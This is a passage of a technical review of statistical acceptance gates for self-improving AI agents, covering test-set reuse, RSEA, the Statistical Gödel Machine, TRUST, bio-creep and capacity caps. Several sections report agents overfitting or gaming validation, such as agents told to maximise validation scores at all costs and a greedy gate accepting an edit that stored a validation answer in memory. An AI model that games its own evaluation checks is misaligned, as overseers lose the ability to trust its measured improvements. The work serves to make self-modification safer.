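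Blum and Hardt also give a version with no step to choose, which requires a gain of one standard error in a paired comparison. They call this test a heuristic because it ignores reuse and the number of tests, but it largely withstood their attack. A follow-up, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small, as it usually is for agents. Another, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), shows that the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same would apply to a system with many parallel proposers that each have their own incumbent but share what they learn.

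All of these mechanisms fail if information about the held-out data reaches the agent in some other way. The Darwin Gödel Machine's parent agents read the logs of their own benchmark runs, which contain far more information than a score. Other approaches allow tasks to be reused and correct for it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) requires more evidence from reused tasks and assumes a limit on the bias that reuse introduces. A capacity cap permits reuse by bounding the error for every version of itself the agent could produce.

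### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years, with much less damage than the theory allows. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) checked this for two popular collections of labelled images. Both studies closely followed the original procedure to build new test sets, then ran existing models on them. The ImageNet study found that the models ranked in almost the same order, and that each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting the quirks of the old images, the best models should have lost part of their lead.

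The classifiers were less accurate on the new images, which the CIFAR-10 study attributes to natural variation in the data. But a gate only has to determine which of two versions is better, so their ranking matters more than their absolute scores.

Evidence from Kaggle, a platform for prediction competitions, is more mixed. Kaggle scores submissions on public test data during a competition and uses private data for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-quality competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions, and found that public and private scores differed by no more than chance would explain. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) compares public and private scores across many competitions and shows large gaps in some.

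Small test sets are more worrying. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. They acknowledged the risk of overfitting, but that isn't evidence that it happened.

The mild results have several possible explanations. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity between the models. A third explanation is that successful methods can be described in a few words, which leaves little room for information about particular test items.

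### Whether an automated proposer is as harmless

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this last explanation on AI research agents. A Claude Opus agent developed models on eight datasets, using validation scores to decide what to try next. A second program summarised the winning method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is roughly a word or part of one). A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from only that summary and the training data. With 32 tokens, the rebuilt models largely matched the originals. A language model with about 30 non-default design choices could still be rebuilt from a 16-token summary, but the result was clearly worse with eight tokens.

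In a stricter version of the Ladder, agents were told only whether each model beat the best so far. Agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw the full score, which suggests that gate designers may be able to hide the score with very little loss in performance.

When the agents instead had access to the validation data and instructions to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short summary, so compression can also serve as a test for overfitting. This test flagged every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of those that were not overfitted.

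Bertran and colleagues give good reason to think that an automated proposer isn't inherently worse than a human researcher, as long as it can't read the validation data and isn't told to exploit it. But their conditions were more favorable than those of most self-editing agents. Their validation sets held at least 5,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, 50 submissions and seven improvements, their bound on the error is 2.4 points for the first accepted model and 4.7 for the last. With 40 tasks, the same formula gives bounds of 27 and 53 points, which are too loose to be useful. Their agents also trained ordinary models, whose design consists of a few familiar choices, whereas an agent's instruction file can hold a special rule for every task the agent once failed.

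Other work on research agents suggests that much apparent overfitting comes from noisy evaluation. Earlier experiments cited by Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that picking the final solution by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap overstates the harm, because picking by test score also favours solutions that got lucky on the test. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the data splits and stopped the agent from doing the scoring, results kept improving with longer runs. They conclude that noisy evaluation, not memorised data, had caused the earlier decline. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) similarly conjectures that the gap grows with the number of different validation methods among an agent's solutions rather than the number of submissions, but does not test this.

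### RSEA and the claim of monotone safety

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) argue in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* that the selection step matters more than what the agent rewrites. Their system, RSEA, keeps the model fixed and evolves three texts: a strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures. In each generation, the agent attempts one set of tasks and rewrites all three texts based on the results. RSEA then scores the rewrite on a separate validation set. The next generation starts from the rewrite if it scores at least as well as the current text. The rewrite becomes the version to deploy only if it scores strictly higher than the best so far, including the original agent with no added text, so RSEA deploys the original if nothing beats it.

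They compared this with ReAct, the base agent it builds on, and with other ways of evolving an agent's context. The benchmarks cover household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), general research questions (GAIA), retail customer service (τ-bench) and online shopping (WebShop).

| Method | What selects the text | ALFWorld, % | GAIA, % | τ-bench, % | WebShop, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing evolves | 64.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 0.429 |
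| GEPA | Results on small validation batches | 63.9 | – | 41.7 | 0.415 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | No validation | 65.4 | – | 51.7 | 0.460 |
| ACE | Best validation score, ties allowed | 66.9 | – | 40.0 | 0.453 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | No validation | 70.7 | – | 36.7 | 0.136 |
| RSEA | Strictly higher validation score | 69.3 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 0.437 |

The evidence that RSEA improves average performance comes from ALFWorld, where it beat ReAct by 4.7 points (p = 0.015, counting five runs of each task as separate observations). Even there, success on object-cleaning tasks fell from 80.0% to 73.5%. RSEA solved one fewer task than ReAct on GAIA and one fewer on τ-bench. On WebShop, it rejected every rewrite and deployed the original agent, so its lead of 0.008 is noise. Agent Workflow Memory, which has no gate, beat ReAct on all three benchmarks where it ran.

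Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 0.136 on WebShop, against 0.429 for the plain agent. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing gate, but the comparison can't isolate the gate's effect because Dynamic Cheatsheet also differs from RSEA in what it writes and when. It keeps rewriting a single document while it works through the test tasks. The result does show that added text can make a working agent much worse, and a validation test would very probably have caught a loss that large.

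Running RSEA on ALFWorld with and without its gate gives a cleaner comparison. Without a separate validation set, the evolved text scored 100% on the tasks used to select it and 66.7% on the test. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a 33-point drop, and it shows that the selection score no longer indicated how well the agent would do on new tasks. With the gate, the test score was 67.3%, so the ungated agent was only 0.6 points worse, and it still beat ReAct's 63.6%. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on WebShop, where the gate rejected every rewrite and so probably made the most difference.

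Nguyen and colleagues call RSEA "monotone-safe" because it never did significantly worse than the original agent. That is a weak standard with so few test tasks. If RSEA and ReAct got different results on a fifth of the 60 τ-bench tasks, RSEA would have to lose by eight tasks, or 13 points, for the difference to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. On GAIA's 30 tasks, at the same rate, it would have to lose by 20 points.

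The algorithm guarantees that the deployed version never has a lower recorded validation score than the original. On τ-bench, the best validation score rose from 0.20 to 0.36 over the generations, but the deployed agent scored 40.0% in testing, compared with 41.7% for the unevolved agent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the guarantee covers the validation set and not every test, particularly when the validation set is small.

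## Controlling error over a whole run

Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of worthless candidates, and the proposer submits 100 of them. The gate accepts five on average. If its decisions are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. PACE allows this because its 5% limit applies to each candidate separately.

Statisticians use two standards for error over a whole run. The stricter one limits the probability of accepting any false change, known as the familywise error rate. The other limits the expected share of acceptances that are false, known as the false discovery rate. A run that accepts 40 changes, two of them false, counts as an error under the stricter standard, although only 5% of its acceptances are false. If every candidate is worthless, the two standards coincide, because any acceptance makes the false share 100%.

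Limiting the share of accepted changes that are bad makes sense when bad changes are small and later rounds can repair them. If a single bad change could do lasting damage, keeping that share low is not enough protection.

### An error allowance for each test

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues aims for the stricter standard. In its revised 2026 version, it works as follows:

1. Choose δ, the acceptable probability of any false acceptance over the whole run.
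2. Screen proposals in any way on development tasks, pick one candidate, and freeze it together with the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. Reserve an error allowance α for this test and record it before seeing any results.
4. Run both versions on the validation tasks, and accept the candidate only if the evidence meets the allowance.
5. Treat the allowance as spent whatever happens, even if the test fails or the system crashes halfway.

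One suitable allowance for the k-th test is

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the hundredth 0.0005%. A designer who knows there will be at most K tests can instead give each one δ/K.

Given everything that happened before test k, the chance that this test produces a false acceptance is at most α_k. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance of at least one false acceptance is at most α₁ + α₂ + …, which is at most δ. The tests need not be independent, and the proposer may learn from every earlier result. But each test must be valid given those results, and a gate that simply scores every candidate on the same tasks breaks that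 condition.

If no false acceptance occurs, every accepted change raises the true score and every rejection leaves the current version in place. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score never falls during the run, though it may not rise either. This guarantee holds only while the scoring rule and the distribution of tasks stay the same, and only if the system installs exactly the version it tested.

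Wu and colleagues also describe a limited way to reuse tasks. After freezing the candidate, the gate draws a new random sample, with replacement, from a fixed pool. The test is valid for the average score over that pool, but not for tasks outside it. In the earlier coin-flip example, this test could correctly certify the rise on the 100 questions even though the agent was still guessing on new ones.

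### How many tasks the guarantee takes

For a fixed-size test based on Hoeffding's inequality, Wu and colleagues give a number of validation tasks that is enough to accept a candidate with true gain μ with probability at least 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))².

For a true gain of two percentage points, with δ = 0.05 and an 80% chance of accepting the candidate, the formula gives about 82,000 paired tasks at the tenth test and about 113,000 at the hundredth.

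These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible pattern of score differences and its bound does not tighten when the two versions tie on many tasks. The table also shows roughly what McNemar's test would need if the versions disagreed on 20% of tasks. The last column gives the fewest wins a candidate with no losses needs to pass PACE's betting test under the same allowances, with the stake at one half.

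| Test | Allowance | Tasks by the Hoeffding formula | Tasks by McNemar's test | Wins needed in PACE's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test at 5% | 5% | 45,000 | 3,100 | 8 |
| 1st test of a run | 2.5% | 51,000 | 3,900 | 10 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 82,000 | 8,600 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 113,000 | 13,800 | 31 |

The choice of test matters more here than the run-level guarantee. Switching from Hoeffding to McNemar divides the requirement by at least eight, while going from a single test to the hundredth in a run multiplies it by 2.5 under Hoeffding and by about 4.5 under McNemar.

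With small validation sets, the guarantee requires much larger gains. Shawn objects that corrections for repeated testing need the number of tests in advance and use up their error budget so fast that the gate misses real gains. The δ/[k(k + 1)] schedule doesn't need the number of tests in advance, but the last column supports the second objection. On PACE's 40 tasks, the tenth candidate would need at least 19 wins, a lead of 47.5 points.

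Eventually the budget effectively runs out. With 40 tasks, the gambler's wealth can multiply by at most about 11 million, which takes 40 straight wins. From the 744th test onward, the required wealth is higher than that, so the gate would reject even a candidate that won every task. Statisticians call this loss of power *alpha-death*. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the allowances have a finite sum and each test can yield only a limited strength of evidence, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite. The gate therefore almost surely stops accepting at some point, even if the proposer keeps finding improvements. Larger validation sets postpone this. Resetting the budget restores power, but the original guarantee then no longer covers the whole run.

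### Tests of the Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu and colleagues first used a problem in which they could compute every true score exactly. The "agent" was a setting of Simpson's rule, a standard method for approximating integrals, and its tasks were to compute 36 integrals to within a given error. Random proposals made the method finer or coarser. A candidate that did better than the incumbent on eight sampled tasks went on to a confirmation test with up to 1,024 pairs. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposals for each acceptance rule.

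| Rule | Runs with any false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after the eight-task screen | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each candidate at 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm with run-level allowances | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation prevented the errors, and the run-level allowances added overhead without further benefit. When Wu and colleagues required more precise integrals, even the eight-task screen produced no false acceptances, and all three rules reached the same score.

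A second simulation mixed helpful, useless and harmful candidates and made each result very noisy. With run-level allowances, 0.15 to 0.20% of runs contained a false acceptance, compared with 3.4 to 4.0% when each test had its own 5% limit. Even the higher rates were far below what one might expect from the opening arithmetic, because the screen removed many useless candidates and the betting test errs less often than its nominal 5%. Nearly all the false acceptances that the allowances prevented were of changes with no effect. The allowances also led the gate to accept fewer improvements. When the best candidates were worth 10 points, it accepted 0.32 per run instead of 1.30.

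The third experiment trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The proposer trained copies of the current model at several learning rates and picked the best on development images. The gate tested the first candidate on 25,000 random draws from the confirmation pool, with an error allowance of 2.5%. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current model on 954, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate, trained from the accepted model, had gained 0.43 points on the development images, and a greedy gate would have accepted it. In confirmation, only the new candidate was right on 401 draws and only the accepted model on 405, so the gate rejected the new candidate. On 12,804 audit images, the accepted change improved accuracy by 12.0 points, and the rejected one would have improved it by 0.04.

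We can't estimate the error rate of a long run from two decisions, and a plain 5% test would have decided both the same way. In the revision, Wu and colleagues also no longer count their reported acceptances on CIFAR-10 and on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, as certified improvements, because the confidence bounds in their plots stayed below zero. They now treat an earlier 40-round ImageNet run as exploratory. The theorem is sound, but it still hasn't been tested on a long run of a real learning system.

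### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, adopts the more lenient standard. It limits the *false evolution rate*:

FER = E[F / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of accepted updates in the run and F is the number of those that lower the true score by at least a tolerance ε. A run that accepts nothing counts as zero. The tolerance amounts to a negative margin, because a candidate can be slightly worse than the incumbent and still count as acceptable.

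The gate starts with a budget q, the largest false evolution rate that the designer will allow. Before each test, it spends an amount c from what remains and sets the error level at

α = c · (R + 1),

where R is now the number of updates accepted so far (a fixed ceiling also applies). Suppose the gate then accepts a bad update. By the end of the run it will be one of at least R + 1 acceptances, so it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the bad share. This happens with probability at most α, so the expected addition is at most α/(R + 1), which is c. Because the amounts spent never total more than q, neither does the expected bad share.

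Each acceptance thus makes later tests easier to pass. In the main experiments, q was 0.30 and a run had 30 rounds, so the gate's default allowance was 0.01 per round. The gate would test at the 1% significance level at first, at 5% after four acceptances and at 10% after nine. Under the Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule with δ = 0.05, the thirtieth test is run at 0.005%, however many candidates have passed.

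TRUST also uses a language model to assess each candidate beforehand and adjust its share of the error budget. Bad advice can waste the budget but can't break the guarantee, because the gate fixes the error level before validation and never exceeds the budget. It is uncertain whether the advice helps. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with it and 43.8% without it, a difference smaller than the standard errors.

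### Correcting for reused tasks

TRUST draws up to 40 tasks per round from a pool of 200, so after ten rounds it has used about nine-tenths of the pool. To correct for reuse, it requires more evidence in proportion to the chance that the next task is reused. The designer chooses the size of the correction, β. On reused tasks, the candidate's average lead must be 2β higher before evidence begins to count in its favour.

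The guarantee then depends on the assumption that reusing tasks does not make an unacceptable candidate look too good. With the main settings of ε = 0.10 and β = 0.01, a candidate that truly loses 10 points or more must still appear to lose at least 8 on reused tasks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine the right β from data.

TRUST's stress test shows how large the bias can get. A greedy gate used the same 20 questions to propose and to validate edits. The validation gain reached 24.4 points, while the score on new questions fell by 2.2 points. One accepted edit stored a validation question about a Lady Gaga album and its answer in the agent's memory. The agent later retrieved that memory for a test question about another group's album, which changed how it selected sources and led it to leave out one it needed. This edit reduced the test score from 54.6% to 48.0%.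 TRUST's main experiments used ten times as many validation tasks, so their bias was probably much smaller, but nobody has shown that it stayed within the two points allowed.

### How TRUST performed

Gao and colleagues compared gates on HotpotQA (questions that require several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading comprehension with calculation) and APPS (programming), using two language models. They did five runs of 30 rounds for each of the six combinations of benchmark and model. They scored the results on 300 separate tasks and counted an accepted update as bad if it didn't raise that score. The table shows averages across the six combinations.

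| Gate | Bad acceptances | Improving candidates accepted | Largest drop during a run, in points | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 0 | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 | 24.8 |

The drops, which Gao and colleagues call drawdowns, are the clearest argument against the greedy gate. In one APPS run, the gate accepted an instruction to check a program against the problem's first example before stopping. Four validation scores rose and two fell, for an average gain of 4 points on 40 tasks. On the 300 test tasks, the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One newly failing program gave the right answer for the problem's first example but not for its second.

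Yet the greedy gate finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average, and ahead of it in two of the six combinations. It accepted many more useful changes, which made up for most of the harm. The experiments also began with agents that had serious planted defects. On HotpotQA, for instance, the initial instructions told the agent to answer every question with the first title it saw. A gate that accepted a few large repairs and then almost nothing would do well here, as PACE did. It accepted fewer bad changes than TRUST, but its final gain was 2.4 points lower.

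In this comparison, the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates in all 30 runs because its Hoeffding test required such large gains. With 40 tasks and even a generous δ of 0.5, an update needed an average lead of 32 points in the first test and 47 in the tenth. The exact paired test from Wu and colleagues' image experiment would accept an update with seven wins and no losses at the tenth test, which is a lead of 17.5 points on pass-or-fail tasks. The poor result is therefore due more to using Hoeffding's inequality with 40 tasks than to controlling error over a whole run.

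TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured rate of 2.78%. It guarantees only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates lose 10 points or more. It doesn't limit useless updates or smaller losses, so the theorem doesn't explain the low measured rate, which is an experimental result. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) also found in *SAGE* that a more conservative statistical gate lowered the regression rate in 19 of 20 settings and matched the standard gate in the other.

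### Small losses that add up

The tolerance gives TRUST most of its power. Gao and colleagues varied it on HotpotQA with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Tolerated loss, in points | Final gain, in points | Bad acceptances | Largest drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 0% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 15 | 11.6 | 58% | 5.33 |

With no tolerance, TRUST accepted nothing. With a tolerance of 15 points, its rate of bad acceptances was almost as high as the greedy gate's 65% in the same setting.

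The jump probably comes from ties. When the gate tests whether a candidate loses 15 points, each tie with the incumbent is evidence that it does not. By TRUST's formula, an edit that changes nothing and ties on 40 fresh tasks builds up a wealth of about 45, enough to pass at an error level of 2.2%. The default schedule reaches that level after two acceptances, or after four if all the tasks were reused. At a tolerance of 10 points, the same edit reaches a wealth of only about 9, so it could pass only at an error level above 10%.

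Repeated small losses are a familiar problem in medicine, known as *bio-creep*. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is no more than slightly worse than an existing one. If each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, effectiveness can decline steadily even though every drug passes its trial. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem in software that manufacturers update under rules the US Food and Drug Administration has approved in advance.

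If a gate tolerates a loss of one point per update, an agent may lose up to 50 points over 50 accepted updates. No update within that tolerance counts as an error, so lowering the permitted error rate would not prevent the decline.

Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose diagnostic models got worse in this way. The gate allowed a loss of up to five points in sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared), as long as the other measure improved. Each new model lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the gate compared each model only with the latest approved version, the approved model ended well below the original on both measures.

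An agent under TRUST can decline in the same way, because TRUST allows a loss at every step and compares the candidate only with the current incumbent. RSEA's working text can also drift, because a tie is enough to replace it. The greedy gate, the *Self-Harness* rule and PACE allow no loss, so an agent under them can decline only through false acceptances. If its conditions hold, the Statistical Gödel Machine limits the probability of accepting even one loss to at most δ.

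Gao and colleagues include the tolerated losses in their lower bound on TRUST's expected final gain:

gain ≥ (1 − e^(−κn)) · P − (accepted losses, up to ε each) − (α × any loss beyond ε, summed over rounds).

Here P is the expected sum of the improvements in all proposed candidates, n is the number of validation tasks per decision, and κ is a constant. More tasks bring the first term closer to P but do not shrink the second. With ε at 10 points, ten accepted updates could lose up to 100 points in total, so the bound allows the agent to end up worse than it began. With the smallest of TRUST's stakes and the constant from the proof, the first term reaches half of P only at about 11,000 tasks per decision, whereas the experiments used 40. At a tolerance of 10 points, the 30-round runs showed only tiny drops, so this decline did not happen there, but the theorem does not rule it out in longer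 runs.

### Comparing with more than the latest version

To prevent losses from accumulating, Feng and colleagues compare each candidate with every version approved so far. Each new version then has to stay within the tolerance of the best earlier one. Their gate runs the comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure, which allows each comparison to use the full error level. For an agent's developers, this would mainly mean extra runs, most of which they could avoid by comparing each candidate only with the original and the best earlier versions.

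A gate that checks only whether each model is acceptable relative to the original can let the software lose most of what it has gained. This happened in another simulation, where the models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. That gate did worst, and the gate that compared each model only with the latest version did best, so the danger of bio-creep depends on what the proposer submits.

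To avoid alpha-death, Feng and colleagues return each allowance to the budget once its test falls outside a moving window, which covered 15 time points in their simulations. The guarantee then applies only within each window. An infinite window would control error over the whole run, but the allowances would never be returned.

They also propose a version that, like TRUST, relaxes its tests as the system succeeds. Its tests relax only when the gate approves a new *benchmark*, a model shown to be better than the previous benchmark. They rejected counting all approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the count by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable relative to the other. TRUST does count all approvals, so a proposer could submit edits that change little, with each acceptance making it easier for a later harmful edit to pass. The share of accepted edits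 that are bad would still stay within its limit, partly because the harmless edits dilute it.

All these guarantees assume that the tasks used for testing still represent the tasks the agent will face. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the original error control holds only if the data come from one unchanging distribution. For agents, an accepted edit can change which tasks arrive. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines the Statistical Gödel Machine's allowances with a correction for such changes, but leaves open whether the whole-run guarantee still holds.

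## Adding a capacity cap to the validation gate

The Statistical Gödel Machine uses up part of its error allowance on every test, so later tests are harder to pass. A designer can avoid this by restricting the agent in advance to a known set of possible versions. If that set is simple enough, one calculation bounds the error for all of them, and the gate can reuse the same validation tasks for any number of decisions.

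Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proposed a gate of this kind in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. Their 2026 revision, retitled *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects the central theorem and one of the gate's two guarantees.

### What VC dimension counts

Learning theorists measure how rich a set of predictors is by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines it for predictors that answer yes or no. A set of predictors *shatters* a group of inputs if, for every possible pattern of yes and no on those inputs, some predictor in the set gives that pattern. The VC dimension, or *capacity*, is the size of the largest group that the set shatters. If the set shatters arbitrarily large groups, its capacity is infinite.

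The rules "answer yes to every number below a", with one rule for each value of a, have capacity 1. They can shatter any single number, because moving a changes the answer, but not two numbers, because no such rule answers no to the smaller and yes to the larger. Rules that answer yes inside an interval have capacity 2. They can shatter two numbers but not three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one.

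For an agent that passes or fails tasks, we can treat each version as a function from tasks to "pass" or "fail". The capacity of a set of versions is the size of the largest group of tasks for which every possible pattern of passes and failures is produced by some version in the set. Suppose an instruction file has room for a separate rule about each of 50 tasks, and each rule can make the agent pass or fail its task. The capacity is then at least 50.

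The earlier coin-flip example, with its 20 groups of questions, has a capacity of exactly 20. With one question from each group, reversals can produce any pattern. Among any 21 questions, at least two share a group and always change together, so some patterns are impossible.

A set of N predictors has capacity at most log₂ N, because k inputs have 2^k patterns and each pattern needs its own predictor. The capacity can be much smaller. For example, a million threshold rules have capacity 1. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't determine capacity either. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a family of sine-wave rules with one parameter and infinite capacity.

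Capacity matters because it determines how much a learner can infer from a sample. Suppose a set of predictors shatters 200 inputs and a learner sees the right answers for 100 of them. Every pattern of answers to the other 100 still fits some predictor in the set, so the sample doesn't help the learner choose among those patterns. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this argument to prove that if a set shatters 2m inputs, then for any method of learning from m examples there is a distribution on which some predictor in the set is perfect, yet the method has at least a one-in-seven chance of ending with an error rate of 12.5% or more.

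When the capacity is a finite number K, the opposite holds. With probability at least 1 − δ over a sample of n inputs, every predictor in the set has a sample error rate close to its true one, with a gap of at most order

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The earlier bound for k candidates fixed in advance works the same way, with ln k in place of K. Using capacity extends the bound to infinite sets of candidates.

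### Everything the agent can become

Wang and colleagues apply these facts to an agent that, like the Gödel machine, changes itself only when it can prove that the change raises its utility. At any moment the agent has a class of predictors and uses the one with the fewest errors on its training data. An edit can replace this class with another. The *reachable set*, which they call the policy-reachable envelope, contains every predictor from every class that appears along any sequence of edits the agent's rule permits.

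They prove that the reachable set is distribution-free learnable if and only if its capacity is finite. "Distribution-free" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of training examples is enough, whatever distribution the tasks come from. The proof applies the two textbook results above to the reachable set.

To see which edits matter, Wang and colleagues divide an agent into five parts.

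| What changes | Example | Effect on the reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | New retrieval memories or code templates | Can enlarge it |
| Architecture | An added planner or verifier | Can enlarge it, through the predictors that the new design makes available |
| Learning procedure | A different learning rate or stopping rule | None, though it affects which predictor the agent ends up with |
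| Computing substrate | A different execution environment | None if the new one can run the same programs |
| The rule for choosing edits | A new policy on which edits to try | Usually restricts it |

Finite capacity does not always guarantee that an agent can learn a task when the substrate changes. Threshold rules on the whole numbers have capacity 1, but Wang and colleagues prove that a learner with a fixed, finite number of memory states cannot learn them. An agent that cut its own memory could therefore lose the ability to learn a very simple task.

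Their example of the theorem is a learner that uses polynomials of growing degree. Suppose a classifier answers yes wherever a polynomial p(x) is above zero. Polynomials of degree d have capacity d + 1 because they can take any chosen signs at d + 1 points, but not at d + 2. Alternating signs at d + 2 points would require d + 1 zeros, and a polynomial of degree d has at most d.

If the agent may raise the degree by one whenever this does not worsen its fit to the training data, it can always do so, because the new class still contains all the old polynomials. With 100 training points, degree 99 is enough to fit any labels perfectly, including labels from coin flips. Although each edit looks harmless, the agent can reach polynomials of every degree, so the reachable set has infinite capacity.

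Wang and colleagues prove that an agent would keep raising its capacity if its utility includes a bonus for capacity itself and some available edit always raises capacity without hurting the fit. A validation score contains no such bonus, so this result does not show that a validation gate drives capacity upward. They reply, correctly, that the boundary does not depend on the bonus, since any rule that permits capacity-raising edits can let the agent cross it. But this shows only that the agent could cross it, not that it would.

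In a simulation of such edits, the proposed gate accepted a few early changes and then no more. Policies designed to be destructive kept enlarging the class of predictors, and their test error worsened. We can't determine from this comparison whether the cap or the validation test caused the difference.

### The Two-Gate rule and its proof

The rule adds a capacity cap to a validation gate with a margin. Write R(h) for the true error rate of predictor h, and R_V(h) for its error rate on n validation tasks. Before looking at those tasks, the designer chooses

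- a set of predictors G with capacity at most K, which includes everything available to the starting agent;
- a margin τ above zero;
- an acceptable probability of failure δ.

These choices determine an error bound ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R(h) and R_V(h) differ by at most ε for every h in G at once. The bound is of order √((K + ln(1/δ))/n). The gate accepts a candidate only if it meets both conditions:

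1. **Validation:** R_V(candidate) ≤ R_V(incumbent) − (2ε + τ).
2. **Capacity:** the candidate's whole class of predictors lies inside G.

Wang and colleagues let K depend on the number of training examples, so an agent with more data may have a higher cap.

The guarantee is that every accepted edit lowers the true error rate by at least τ. Suppose the error bound holds, and a candidate passes. Then:

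- R(candidate) ≤ R_V(candidate) + ε, because the candidate is in G.
- R_V(candidate) + ε ≤ R_V(incumbent) − (2ε + τ) + ε, because the candidate passed the validation condition.
- The right-hand side equals R_V(incumbent) − ε − τ.
- R_V(incumbent) − ε − τ ≤ R(incumbent) − τ, because the incumbent is in G too, so its validation error exceeds its true error by at most ε.

The 2ε term covers the worst case, in which the validation score is ε too high for the candidate and ε too low for the incumbent. Because the bound holds for all of G at once, the probability of failure is δ for the entire run, regardless of the number of decisions. The threshold is also the same for every candidate.

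### How large a lead the rule requires

The theory determines ε only up to a constant. The table lists 2ε in percentage points, assuming a constant of 1 and 95% confidence. A candidate must beat the incumbent by 2ε plus the margin.

| Capacity cap | 40 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks | 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 12.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | Over 100 | 22.8 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | Over 100 | 64.2 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
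| 1,000 | Over 100 | Over 100 | 63.3 | 20.0 |

With 10,000 tasks, a cap of 10 is workable for large improvements. A cap of 1,000 would block almost every candidate, and no candidate could pass with a cap above about 2,500. PACE used 40 tasks, which is too few for any cap above 6.

The constant could change these figures a lot. For a finite set of 1,024 versions, which has capacity at most 10, Hoeffding's inequality gives an exact requirement of 4.6 points with 10,000 tasks, compared with 7.2 in the table. For infinite sets, the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove in full gives an ε of more than 100 points at capacity 10, so nothing would pass. They note that a tighter bound exists, but they state it without specifying the constants.

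The coin-flip example had 100 questions and a capacity of 20, which gives an ε of 48 points. The greedy gate's validation score had drifted 19 points above the true score, so the bound held easily. However, the rule would also have rejected every edit, because each needed a lead of 96 points and could change at most five of the 100 answers.

The margin limits how many edits the gate can ever accept. After N accepted edits, the true error rate has fallen by at least Nτ. It cannot fall below R*, the lowest error rate that any predictor in G comes close to. So if the starting agent has error rate R₀,

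N ≤ (R₀ − R*) / τ.

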